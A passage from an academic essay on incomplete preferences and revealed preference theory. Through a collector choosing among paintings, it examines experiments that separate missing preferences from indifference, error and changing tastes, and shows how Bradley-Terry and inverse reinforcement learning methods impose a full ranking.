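| w for z | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| w for x | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| x for w | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| x for z | 4 | 2 | −2 |
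| z for w | 0 | 2 | −6 |
| z for x | 2 | 4 | −10 |

Like the collector, this owner accepts z for w and refuses everything else. Their choices match because, when a swap raises one quality and lowers the other, the collector's two weightings both favour it only if the gain is more than three times the loss. The theories therefore make the same prediction about every possible swap of one painting for another, and any answer that refuted one would also refute the other.

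So the charge of untestability applies only to models that leave the effect of ownership open, or that let the economist choose the reference point after seeing the choices. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) reports an experiment showing that more definite models can fail. The experiment varied whether the status quo and its alternative were ambiguous, meaning that people didn't know the relevant probabilities. People were biased towards the status quo when only one of the two was ambiguous, whichever it was, but not when both or neither were. Neither loss aversion nor Truman Bewley's model of incomplete preferences predicted this. The result is a problem for both kinds of theory, but it is also evidence that they are testable.

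Mandler's objection about welfare is harder to answer. In the table, the owner of x prefers x to z by 2 points, and the owner of z prefers z to x by 10. An economist who measures the reference point can learn which of these preferences is active, but not which painting would be better for the person to have.

One common response is to treat the influence of ownership as a mistake and remove it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2015) criticizes the general practice, in which economists treat departures from standard theory as errors and try to reconstruct the underlying preferences. In the collector's case, removing the extra weight on losses would leave a complete ranking that weights beauty and history equally. The collector has never adopted that weighting, so economists who called the ranking the collector's true preference would be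 inventing a judgement.

### Preference as a summary of choices

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer give a different reply in their essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*, published in a 2008 collection. Hausman quotes their statement that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach. According to Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), they accept that psychological and neurological research can be useful to economists. But they object to using evidence about the brain to reject economic models, because they read the models as claims only about choices.

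The game theorist Ken Binmore takes a similar view. On his account, the economist assigns x a higher utility than y because the person chooses x over y. He warns against reversing this explanation and saying that the person chooses x because it has more utility.

This reading lets a theorist concede everything Mandler says about the collector. If some people maintain the status quo and so choose intransitively, the standard model predicts their choices badly and economists need a better model for them. The theorist does not have to show that the collector ought to choose differently, and so no longer has to defend either axiom.

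It also no longer gives grounds for calling its agents rational in any sense that matters to them. Sugden (1991) argues that choices are consistent only relative to some theory that can predict them, and that every theory of choice must assume some consistent pattern. If rationality is just consistency, as some economists hold, "rational-choice theory" is therefore a tautology. Status quo maintenance is a regular pattern, so by this standard the collector is as rational as anyone who satisfies both axioms.

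### Thoma's defence

*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) makes the most developed recent case for reading preferences as choices. Thoma doesn't deny that people have minds or that their motives are worth studying, but she leaves motives out of the model, mainly because they vary so much. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long deliberation, and researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. If preferences are patterns of choice, one formal theory covers all these cases, provided the agents respond consistently to what they believe or notice about their situation.

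Thoma also argues that preferences in decision theory don't look like ordinary desires. Suppose someone drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. These choices fit a consistent ranking only if the options are as detailed as "coffee on a day with no important meeting". Ordinary explanations mention only simpler desires, such as a taste for coffee and a wish to stay calm. Thoma doubts that people usually judge the detailed options before they drink. In her view, the ranking summarizes what the person does, and an observer can use it to work out the simpler desires behind those choices.

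If Thoma is right that people rarely judge such detailed options, that supports Mandler's claim that judgements have gaps, but not the idea that choices will be transitive. A theorist who follows Thoma has to find out by observation whether they are.

Beck (2024) replies in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists can ignore the details of motivation without reducing preferences to choices. Under functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so different psychological processes can count as the same preference. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* compares preferences to electrons, which are real although physicists can't observe them directly. It denies that treating preferences as real commits economists to explaining behaviour by brain processes.

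Beck also thinks a claim about the process rules out more than a summary does. An observer who saw Thoma's coffee drinker only on days without meetings could summarize her choices by ranking coffee above tea, but that ranking would be false as a claim about how she decides. Likewise, someone who visited the collector only while x hung on the wall would rank x above both other paintings, and would be wrong about what the collector does when z hangs there instead.

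Critics also object that a preference can't explain a choice if it is nothing more than that choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that we can explain many facts by bringing them under one pattern, without naming a cause. That seems enough for predicting demand, but it doesn't show whether the pattern is good for the person whose choices follow it.

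### Beliefs in the description of options

Hausman's main argument against all such views is that we can infer someone's preferences from their choices only if we also know their beliefs. Romeo's case showed this for actual choices, but the argument applies equally to Binmore's version, which defines preference by what someone would choose. Hausman imagines giving King Charles two buttons, a blue one that keeps the United States in NATO and a red one that makes it leave. Even if we know what Charles wants, we can't predict which he would press unless we know what he believes the buttons do.

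In *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma grants that beliefs matter but puts them into the description of the options. As Beck reports, she sets two conditions:

1. The description must fit what the agent believes about the available actions and their consequences, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other.
2. The description must include any feature the agent perceives if its presence or absence would change what the agent chooses.

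Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. By the first condition, Sam has chosen to eat avocado, so the choice does not reveal a preference for wasabi. Similarly, Romeo chose death over life without Juliet. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism. The economist needs to know how agents see their options but can still define preference as choice.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that beliefs come in degrees. Someone who suspects that an apple is wax may or may not take it, depending on how strong the suspicion is and how bad getting wax would be. To describe that option, an economist needs probabilities as well as a list of what the agent believes. Schwarz also suggests that the simplest version of revealed preference theory escapes Hausman's objection, because it assumes that agents know which goods they will get from their choices.

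Beck objects to the second condition, asking why the description of Sen's apple should mention that it is the last one but not the colour of the basket. Thoma can reply that only the first feature changes what the guest does. Beck thinks the obvious explanation is that the guest cares whether the apple is the last one. If so, Thoma's condition picks out the same features as rival proposals that openly rely on people's motives, and it uses the same information, described differently.

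The two approaches may give different results for the collector. Ownership changes what the collector chooses, so Thoma's condition includes it in the description, and the collector's choices become transitive. But the collector doesn't care about ownership, which affects choice only through a rule for handling unranked paintings. A proposal based on what the collector values would leave ownership out, and the intransitivity would remain. Beck could avoid this difference by counting the rule among the collector's motives, but then a motive needn't be something that makes an option better in the collector's view.

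Thoma's condition therefore depends less on values than Beck suggests. It also puts the descriptive reading in the same position as the theorist who split the options at the start. Adding every feature that changes a choice helps to describe the collector, but transitivity is then no longer a test of how well the collector chooses.

### Whether the summary can measure welfare

Long before these exchanges, Sen (1973) argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that the revealed preference approach made sense only if choices revealed something beyond themselves. One of his cases was the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did, but both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. If they follow a code that forbids confessing, a summary of their choices correctly ranks silence above confession but omits how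 they judge the sentences. Those judgements explain why the code benefits them both and why each would still gain by breaking it alone.

In *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, Hédoin (2016) finds that the contemporary version of the theory escapes part of Sen's critique. But he thinks it still can't easily accommodate incomplete preferences, the difficulty the collector raises.

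Gul and Pesendorfer have a consistent answer about welfare. They use "welfare" to mean what people would choose, and ask how well institutions serve those choices. They don't want economics to improve people's decisions. But a statement about welfare in this sense contains no advice for the agent. Telling the collector that keeping x maximizes the owner's welfare would only repeat that the owner of x keeps it.

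Mandler's objection about welfare therefore applies to a summary of choices even when the summary predicts perfectly. The collector and the loss-averse owner answer every offer in the same way. Suppose each owns x and sends it away for cleaning, and the workshop loses it and returns z instead. If a coin is worth one point, both would have asked for at least two coins to agree to this exchange. Two coins would make up for a loss to the loss-averse owner, but the collector would not have been worse off without them, because for the collector z is neither better nor worse than x. The collector would have asked for two coins because that is the point at which the exchange starts to be an improvement under both weightings. The workshop can't work out from records of past swaps which customer it has harmed.

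An economist could add the premise that when people judge one option better and know what they are getting, they choose that option. Choices would then be evidence about welfare again. The collector takes z over w whichever is already on the wall, which suggests that z serves the collector's aims better. But the premise is a claim about judgement, and the descriptive reading was meant to avoid such claims. We also can't use it to rank x and z, because the collector keeps whichever is already there.

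## Telling a missing preference from indifference, error and changed tastes

The workshop couldn't tell from records of swaps which customer it had harmed, but other evidence might show this. Someone who takes x over z one week and z over x the next may be unable to rank the two paintings, but they may also find them equally good, have made a mistake, or have come to care more about history during the week. Researchers have tried several ways of separating these explanations. The table compares a collector who finds x and z equally good with one who can't rank them.

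| What the observer does | If x and z are equally good | If x and z are unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a coin to z | The collector takes z and the coin | The collector may still take x |
| Lets the collector pick several paintings from each menu | The collector picks both or neither | A third painting may rule out one but not the other |
| Charges a fee to postpone the choice | The collector doesn't pay | The collector may pay |
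| Charges a fee to toss for it | The collector doesn't pay | The collector may pay |
| Changes which painting the collector owns | The collector swaps for a slightly better version of the other | The collector may refuse even that swap |

### Adding a small bonus

An observer can turn the small-improvement argument into an experiment by adding a coin to one of the options. A collector who takes x over z plus a coin may simply prefer x, so the observer also needs to see the collector take z over x when no coin is on offer. If the coin is worth having, no fixed, complete and transitive ranking fits both choices. But a mistake, or a change of taste between the two choices, would explain them just as well.

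The bonus also has to be the right size. One too small to notice may not break even a real tie, while one that is too large makes the option it is added to better under both weightings. If a coin is worth one point, adding three coins to z would have this effect.

A researcher can ask at what amount of money a person's choice would change, instead of trying one bonus. Someone with a complete ranking has a single switching point, while someone with a gap in their ranking has a range of amounts over which neither option is better. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie looked for such a range in a study they report in the supplement to *Choices Without Preferences*. They adapted a method from Bonini and colleagues, who had asked some Italians for the smallest height that makes a man tall and others for the greatest height at which a man is not tall. The average answers were 181.5 cm and 160.5 cm,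 leaving a 21 cm range that people apparently didn't want to put in either category.

The mug study showed 470 business undergraduates a picture of a university mug, and the analysis kept 464 of them. Each student filled in the amount in one of four sentences:

| Sentence | Students | Average amount |
|---|---|---|
| I would sell the mug for any amount above … | 115 | $11.23 |
| I would buy the mug for any amount below … | 118 | $7.02 |
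| I would take the money rather than the mug for any amount above … | 116 | $9.50 |
| I would take the mug rather than the money for any amount below … | 115 | $7.36 |

The sellers imagined that they already owned the mug, so loss aversion could explain why they asked for $4.21 more than the buyers offered. But in the last two rows nobody imagined already owning the mug, and a gap of $2.14 remained. Sher and his colleagues attribute both gaps to conservatism, meaning that people are reluctant to commit to an arbitrary choice and so name only amounts at which they feel sure.

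The study is good evidence that such gaps don't require ownership, but weaker evidence that missing preferences cause them. Each student answered only one question, so the gaps are between groups and don't show a range in any one student's mind. The choices were also hypothetical. A student who thought the mug was worth about $8, but wasn't certain, might have left a safety margin. The study also doesn't establish that ownership widened the gap, since the difference between $4.21 and $2.14 fell just short of statistical significance.

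### Picking several options, or none

In most experiments people must pick exactly one option, which hides both indifference and missing preferences. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, challenged the common belief that the preferences revealed by choices must be complete. They relaxed the weak axiom of revealed preference and showed that choices could then be used to distinguish indifference from a missing preference. In their model, people are willing to choose any option on the menu unless they prefer another one to it.

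In the collector's case, adding z to the menu {w, x} rules out w but not x, so w and x are not tied. No menu of these three paintings separates x from z in this way, because none of them beats z. Adding a slightly better version of z would separate them, since it would rule out z but not x. An observer could also notice that z beats w but x does not, which is impossible if x and z are equally good.

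Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, points out a weakness in this test. Someone who always takes two options together or leaves both may be indifferent between them, or may be unable to rank them when they compare in the same way with everything else. The choices are identical in either case, so the test can't confirm indifference, although it can detect a missing preference.

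The distinction can be drawn more sharply if people are allowed to postpone their choice. Under a second model, which Gerasimou calls dominant choice, people choose only if some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise they wait. Such a collector would take z from {w, z} but postpone whenever x was on the menu with another of the three paintings. Two options are tied if, when both are available, the person always takes both or neither, and sometimes takes both. They are unranked if the person never takes either while the other is available. Under this model, replacing a tie with a gap changes behavior, because the person waits instead of choosing.

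Gerasimou tested these models on people at the University of St Andrews. The options were six bundles of gift cards, each worth £20. Every person saw 50 menus of two, three or four bundles, and could tick as many bundles as they liked on each menu. Of the 273 people in the analysis, 138 had to tick at least one bundle and 135 could postpone instead. At the end, the computer brought back one menu at random, and each person received a bundle from it. Postponing cost 30p and changing one's mind cost £1.20, both taken from an initial £2.40. Anyone who had ticked everything on the menu received one of its bundles at random.

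Gerasimou then counted how many of each person's 50 decisions would have to change to fit each model perfectly. An earlier version of the study gives the number of people within ten changes of their best model:

| Best model | Had to choose (138) | Could postpone (135) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive preferences | 64 | 33 |
| Gaps, taking anything unbeaten | 12 | 7 |
| Gaps, postponing when nothing is at least as good as the rest | 0 | 38 |
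| No model within ten changes | 62 | 57 |

In the final version of *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) reports that about 55% of people fit one of the models well, with 33% fitting complete preferences best and 22% fitting incomplete preferences best. Random choice is unlikely to explain almost all of these good fits, because in the earlier version, simulated people choosing at random needed at least 18 changes to fit any of the models. The exception is a person who postponed on 42 of the 50 menus. Someone who postponed on the same menus and chose at random on the other eight could have fitted as well.

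A model with gaps fitted 57 people best, and 36 of them had both ties and gaps. One of the 36 ticked both A and D when the menu had only those two bundles, but ticked only D and E when the menu was A, C, D and E. So A and D were not tied for this person. Thirty of the 36 could postpone choosing, and the dominant-choice model fitted those thirty best.

The split between complete and incomplete preferences depends partly on how Gerasimou settled draws. The complete model drew with the first model of gaps for 92 people and with the second for 39, and he counted them all as having complete preferences. Draws with the first model are to be expected, because indifference and a missing preference can lead someone to tick the same options. The experiment therefore shows that some people's choices fit gaps better than a complete ranking, but not that everyone else has a complete ranking.

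Gerasimou also chose which menus people saw. Researchers working with existing records can't do that, which makes the problem harder. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that, without completeness, testing whether choices fit a preference is computationally hard and may even require infinitely many observations. Cajueiro and Ribeiro developed tools for existing records, including those that contain only some of the options a person would have taken, and used them to compare complete and incomplete preferences on data from three earlier experiments.

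If a record shows only one pick from each menu, missing preferences can explain any set of choices, because an agent who ranked nothing could have made any of those picks. Universal indifference can explain any purchase data in the same way. Gerasimou's design avoids this problem by letting people tick more than one bundle. Someone who ranked nothing, and ticked any bundle to which they preferred no other, would tick every bundle. People did this on only 7 to 8% of menus.

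### What postponing can mean

About half of the people who could postpone did so at least once. They postponed on 12% of the menus with two bundles, 7% of those with three and 4% of those with four. On average they took about 6 seconds to postpone with two bundles, 10 with three and 13 with four, which suggests that they were considering the bundles and not just hurrying through the experiment.

People who could postpone also chose more consistently. Seventeen of the 135 who could postpone were perfectly consistent, compared with 5 of the 138 who couldn't. Fourteen of those 17 had postponed at least once. Part of the difference may arise because people who skip menus make fewer choices that can conflict. But when Gerasimou simulated people choosing at random from the same menus, practically none were perfectly consistent. Transitive judgements with gaps would produce this greater consistency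 if people skipped the menus they found hardest.

An earlier experiment with headphones had a similar result. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, found people who departed from the standard theory by postponing choices rather than by choosing inconsistently. The dominant-choice model fitted most of them better than a model with complete preferences did. The data couldn't distinguish indifference from a missing preference, because people could pick only one pair at a time.

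People also postpone choices for reasons other than a missing preference. They may dislike every option, or expect to learn something useful. Gerasimou made these reasons less likely by using popular shops near the university and giving no further information about the bundles. Even so, someone might expect to know by the end of the session whether they wanted coffee or groceries, and pay 30p to keep both options open.

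People who lack a preference don't always want to postpone the choice, either. In *How vague can one be?*, Manzini and Mariotti (2004) imagine a man taking a woman to a film and dinner on their first date. He can't decide between a cheap bar, which might make him look stingy, and an expensive restaurant, which might look like trying too hard. One cinema is next to the bar, another is next to the restaurant, and a third is near both. Going to the third would let him decide after the film, but worrying about dinner would spoil the film. So he prefers to choose now, although he still has no view about which dinner is better.

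Manzini and Mariotti conclude that it is reasonable to define a missing preference as a wish to postpone the choice if preferences are choices, but not if they are judgements. So if preferences are judgements, someone's being willing to pay for delay is some evidence that a preference is missing, but their being unwilling to pay is little evidence against it.

### Paying for a coin toss

Someone who finds two options equally good may be happy to toss a coin, but has no reason to pay for the toss. Gerasimou cites experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva, among others, in which people accepted a small cost to let chance choose between money lotteries. He also cites Cettolin and Riedl's 2019 study of choice under uncertainty as one that uses patterns of randomizing to look for incomplete preferences.

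The difficulty is that having a gap doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to pay. Suppose the collector must choose between x and a painting v with the opposite ratings, 1 for beauty and 7 for historical interest. Tossing a fair coin gives the average of their scores:

| Option | 3a + b | a + 3b | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| v | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| Coin toss | 16 | 16 | 16 |

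Under the first weighting, x is better than the toss, and under the second, v is. The collector therefore can't rank the toss against either painting, even if the toss costs a coin. Paying for the toss would be permissible, but so would picking a painting for free.

The cautious collector, who judges every option by its lowest score, would pay up to six coins for the toss, because it scores 16 and each painting scores 10. But this collector has a complete ranking, so paying to randomize may reflect caution, or a dislike of being responsible for the choice, rather than a missing preference.

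In Gerasimou's experiment, people could get a random bundle by ticking everything on a menu. Only seven of the 273 people did this often enough to suggest a taste for randomizing and did not also fit one of the preference models. People who had to choose ticked everything slightly more often than people who could postpone (8.4% of menus versus 6.9%), so some may have used the random draw as a substitute for postponing.

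### Changing what people own

In a 1989 experiment, Jack Knetsch compared choices with and without ownership. When participants chose between two goods, almost half took the first. When they were given the first good and allowed to exchange it for the second, about 90% kept it. Most of those who would otherwise have chosen the second good must have been reluctant to switch.

Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, use this result to support a theory in which each observation records the menu and also what the person already owns, if anything. People first rule out whatever doesn't appeal to them as a replacement for what they have. They then choose the option with the highest utility from what remains. Three of the theory's axioms constrain choices as follows:

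- Among problems with the same starting point, choices obey the weak axiom.
- Owning an option never makes a person less willing to choose it over another.
- If what a person owns is so bad that they would never insist on keeping it, owning it doesn't affect their choice.

Under a stronger version of the second axiom, "appealing" means better on several criteria at once, as it does for the collector. Only z appeals to the collector when they own w, and nothing does when they own x or z. Varying what a person owns can therefore reveal the criteria behind their refusals.

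The theory accounts for the effect of ownership, but it still assigns a complete utility ranking to people who own nothing. If the collector arrives without a painting and takes x, the theory must rank x at least as high as z, although the collector has made no such judgement.

Choices made without ownership can still separate the collector from the loss-averse owner, who gave the same answers to every offered swap. The loss-averse owner weights beauty and history equally, so x is worth 8 points and z is worth 10. With no painting to lose, this person always takes z over x, even if x comes with a coin, whereas the collector might take either. If the collector took x, an observer could rule out this kind of loss aversion, but if the collector happened to take z every time, the observer couldn't tell the two apart.

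Mandler (2009) showed that a series of swaps can leave people worse off if the options are unranked but not if they are tied, which suggests another test. Suppose someone gives up painting z for x and then x for w, but always chooses z over w when offered both. Then at least one of the swaps was not between equally good paintings.

This test mainly detects careless traders. Someone who sticks with what they have refuses the first swap and never completes the series. The observer then has to rely on refusals, which could also come from indifference combined with a reluctance to bother trading. Adding a coin as a bonus helps again. If a person refuses x and a coin when they own z, and refuses z and a coin when they own x, indifference can't explain both refusals unless avoiding a swap is worth at least a coin to them.

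### Two rankings for one person

These tests check whether people's judgments differ from their choices. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) puts both into a single theory by giving each person two rankings. The first contains the comparisons the person finds obvious, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The second contains everything the person might choose from a pair, and is complete but may be intransitive.

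Two conditions connect the rankings. First, if the person is sure that z is better than w, they always choose z over w. Second, if they would choose x over z in some circumstance, and are sure that z is better than w, they would also choose x over w in some circumstance.

The collector meets both conditions. Nishimura and Ok also prove that any pair of rankings that meets them can be built from a set of transitive rankings. The obvious comparisons are those on which the whole set agrees, and a choice is possible if at least one ranking in the set supports it. For the collector, the set contains the two weightings, which agree about z and w but disagree about x and z.

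This is a precise version of Mandler's distinction between judgement and choice, but the fact that someone's choices fit it doesn't establish that they have gaps in their preferences. Nishimura and Ok show that it also covers people who can't perceive small differences, people who choose to avoid regret, and people who follow a consultant's advice when unsure. The second coffee drinker's choices fit it too, although she can rank every cup.

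### Changing tastes and real cycles

So far the observer has assumed that the person's preferences stay the same. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober give an example in *Transitivity of Preferences* of how this assumption can mislead. A student meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places: the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, and chooses the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre equally often, so her majority choices form a cycle. But she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking changes from day to day but is transitive every time.

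Their test allows for such changes. Let P(x, y) be the probability that someone chooses x over y. If every choice comes from some complete and transitive ranking without ties, then for any three options:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

This holds because any ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z. For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, or exactly 1. Another adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but his total is 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can explain these percentages.

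Regenwetter and his colleagues reanalysed data from more than 20 studies of intransitive choice, including Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment, in which eight students chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. Other researchers had already found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant under the correct statistical test. Of 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices, 12 broke the inequalities and only 4 did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. Regenwetter and his colleagues conclude that most apparent evidence of intransitive preferences is consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

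Pooled data make this a lenient test of whether individuals' preferences are transitive, because different people's choices can cancel out. Two people with opposite cycles would together choose each option in every pair half the time. The reanalysis shows that the usual evidence for intransitivity is weak, but it doesn't show that individuals rarely have intransitive preferences.

The test can also make a missing preference look like a cycle. Suppose again that the observer watches ten choices from each pair. The collector starts with w in six of the choices between w and x, and with x in six of the choices between x and z, and always keeps what they have. They never take w over z. The left side of the inequality is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 0 = 1.2, so the collector fails. If they had started with w in only four of the first set of choices and x in only four of the second, the total would have been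 0.8 and they would have passed. The collector's judgements are the same in both cases, so the result depends on which items they started with.

A collector who adopted one of the two weightings at random before each choice would always pass, and so would one whose tastes really alternated between beauty and history. Their choices would have the same probabilities. To tell a missing preference from a change of taste, the observer would need other evidence, such as whether the collector feels able to rank the paintings when choosing.

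Regenwetter and his colleagues argue that forced choice builds completeness into every observation, so an experiment that uses it can't test transitivity alone. A significant violation might mean only that the person couldn't rank some pair.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to look for preference cycles that neither errors nor changing tastes can explain. People usually decide faster and more consistently when they have a strong preference, so a quicker choice suggests a stronger preference at that moment. Under certain conditions, researchers can combine response times with how often a person chooses each option to identify which one the person prefers, without assuming any particular pattern of error.

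They applied the method to two existing experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. Of the sets of options for which the method revealed all the preferences, 19% in one experiment and 14% in the other contained real cycles. The most common cycles resembled Fred's choice of lunch. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which brought them back to the lottery they started with.

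Those percentages exclude comparisons where the method couldn't identify a preference, so they don't mean that 14 to 19% of all choices are cyclic. They are compatible with Regenwetter's finding that variation explains most apparent cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues provide stronger evidence that some cycles remain, because their method allows for both errors and changing transitive preferences. But the method can't be used to find missing preferences, because it assumes that people either prefer one of any two options or are indifferent between them.

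Response times alone wouldn't identify missing preferences either. In Gerasimou's experiment, people who took longer tended to choose less consistently. Hard comparisons could explain this, but so could differences in ability or a habit of having second thoughts.

### Consistent choices from incomplete judgements

A collector who follows the precedent rule can have the same gaps and pass all these tests. Suppose the collector takes x over z the first time, and from then on ranks x first, z second and w third.

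Owning z no longer makes the collector keep it, because precedent favours x. The collector has no reason to pay for a delay or a coin toss, having already decided. If the collector remembers the precedent easily, even the response times may look like those of someone with a clear preference.

Taking x over z doesn't settle whether to take x over z with a bonus of one coin, so the collector may choose either and then treat that choice as binding too. Further offers would eventually fix a single bonus, between nothing and two coins, at which the collector switches from x to z. An observer would mistake this amount for the extra value the collector places on x, when it only reflects a series of arbitrary choices.

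Another collector with the same judgements might take z over x the first time, and later w over x. This collector would then rank z first, w second and x third, just as consistently as the first collector. Neither collector ever judged x better or worse than the other two paintings. The same can happen with more than three paintings. Szpilrajn's theorem, which Nishimura and Ok use, states that any transitive ranking with gaps can be extended to a complete and transitive one. Someone whose judgements are transitive but incomplete therefore always has at least one consistent way of choosing that respects them.

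Some of the people Gerasimou's complete model fitted best may have been following precedents of this kind. Their choices are good evidence that a complete ranking predicts what they do, but not that they had that ranking before the experiment or agree with it now.

A researcher could look for precedents by randomly influencing people's first choice. Suppose half of a large group start with x and the other half with z, and most people keep what they have. If those who kept x later choose x when they own neither, and those who kept z choose z, the first choice probably created the ranking, though it might have done so by changing what people like. To tell an arbitrary precedent from a new taste, the researcher would have to ask participants whether they now think the painting they chose is better.

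## What a method that assumes a full ranking infers from such choices

Most methods for learning preferences from choices skip the tests that could detect a gap. They assume that the person ranks every option, represent the ranking by a utility function, and treat any inconsistency as noise. A computer can then turn almost any record of choices, including the collector's, into a score for every option.

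### One utility function plus noise

The simplest of these methods uses choices between pairs. It gives each option i a score θᵢ and assumes that the agent chooses i over j with probability

P(i over j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Developers rely on this model when they train language models on human feedback, as Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. People compare pairs of answers, and the fitted scores determine which answers the training reinforces.

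In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act in a longer series of situations and looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × EU), where EU is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, and α measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the best action becomes almost certain. With only two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with θ = α × EU.

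Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, made the link to preferences explicit. They base the general problem of finding out someone's preferences on two assumptions. The first is that events have a partial order, which allows some pairs of events to be unranked. The second is that every event has a numerical utility, which rules out unranked pairs because any two numbers can be compared.

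Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call revealed preference theory similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning, because it also infers what agents want by assuming that they choose what they want. But Krishnamurthy notes that revealed preference theory first checks whether any utility function fits the recorded choices, whereas classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent's behaviour is optimal and estimates the reward directly.

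### Fitting scores to the collector

Suppose an observer records the same large number of choices from each pair of paintings, and the collector follows status quo maintenance. For each pair, the collector already owns one painting in half the choices and the other painting in the other half. The collector then always chooses z over w, and chooses x half the time when the alternative is z or w.

The best-fitting scores have a useful property: each painting's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For every three choices, one from each pair, z wins 1.5 times on average, x wins once and w wins 0.5 times. These totals are evenly spaced, so x's score lies halfway between the other two. Let the scores be d for z, 0 for x and −d for w, and write q for exp(d). Matching z's wins against x and w gives

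q/(1 + q) + q²/(1 + q²) = 1.5,

which simplifies to q³ − q² − q − 3 = 0, so q is about 2.13. The fitted model therefore ranks z first, x second and w third. It gives z a chance of 2.13/3.13, or 68%, against x, and 4.54/5.54, or 82%, against w.

Now suppose the collector happens to own x in 90% of the comparisons that include it. The average wins become 1.8 for x, 1.1 for z and 0.1 for w. Write X and W for the exponentials of the scores of x and w, and set z's to 1. Then

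X/(X + 1) + X/(X + W) = 1.8,

W/(W + 1) + W/(W + X) = 0.1.

The solution is X ≈ 4.53 and W ≈ 0.088. This time x ranks first, with a 4.53/5.53 ≈ 82% chance of being chosen over z and a 4.53/4.62 ≈ 98% chance of being chosen over w.

| Choice | Actual rate, x owned half the time | Fitted | Actual rate, x owned 90% of the time | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z over w | 100% | 82% | 100% | 92% |
| x over z | 50% | 32% | 90% | 82% |
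| x over w | 50% | 68% | 90% | 98% |

The collector's judgements are the same in both cases. The cases differ in who happened to own which item, and the method uses that to fill in the missing judgement. When an observer sees every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total wins. If the collector owns x in a share s of x's comparisons with each other option, the wins are 2s for x, 2 − s for z and 1 − s for w. So x comes first if s is above two thirds, last if s is below one third, and in the middle otherwise, which means the method can produce any ranking that keeps z above w.

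A million choices of the same kind would give nearly the same scores as a thousand, with narrower margins of error, so the observer would only become more confident in a ranking that the collector doesn't have.

A careful observer could still notice the problem by comparing the fitted rates with the actual ones. No set of scores can produce the rates in the first column. If x wins half the time against z and half the time against w, all three scores must be equal, yet z always beats w. The observer could then explain the pattern by recording which painting the collector owned. But this requires questioning the model instead of only fitting it to more choices.

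The error can also spread to judgements the collector does have. Suppose the observer assumes that each score is a weighted sum, αa + βb, of a painting's ratings for beauty and historical interest. In the second case, x scores 1.51 more than z, and z scores 2.43 more than w. Given the paintings' ratings, 2α − 4β = 1.51 and α + β = 2.43, so α is 1.87 and β is 0.56. The observer concludes that the collector values a point of beauty 3.35 times as much as a point of historical interest, but the collector considers no ratio above 3 reasonable.

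An agent buying for the collector might then trade z for a painting rated 6 for beauty and 1.8 for historical interest, because the new painting has a slightly higher fitted score. But the collector judges the new painting worse, since it scores 19.8 and 11.4 under the collector's two weightings and z scores 20 under both. In the first case, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.4, which is within the reasonable range, but the collector never adopted it.

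### Separating goals from the way an agent pursues them

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long known that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function. Moving rewards from a later step to an earlier one doesn't change which actions are best, and neither does adding the same number to every reward. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition under which an observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, from two experts who share it but act in different environments or discount the future at different rates. No number of experts is enough if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what the experts do.

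This remedy doesn't apply to the collector, because it relies on the experts acting optimally for one shared reward, apart from a known tendency to vary their actions. Watching the collector in more galleries would produce more choices that depend on what the collector happened to own.

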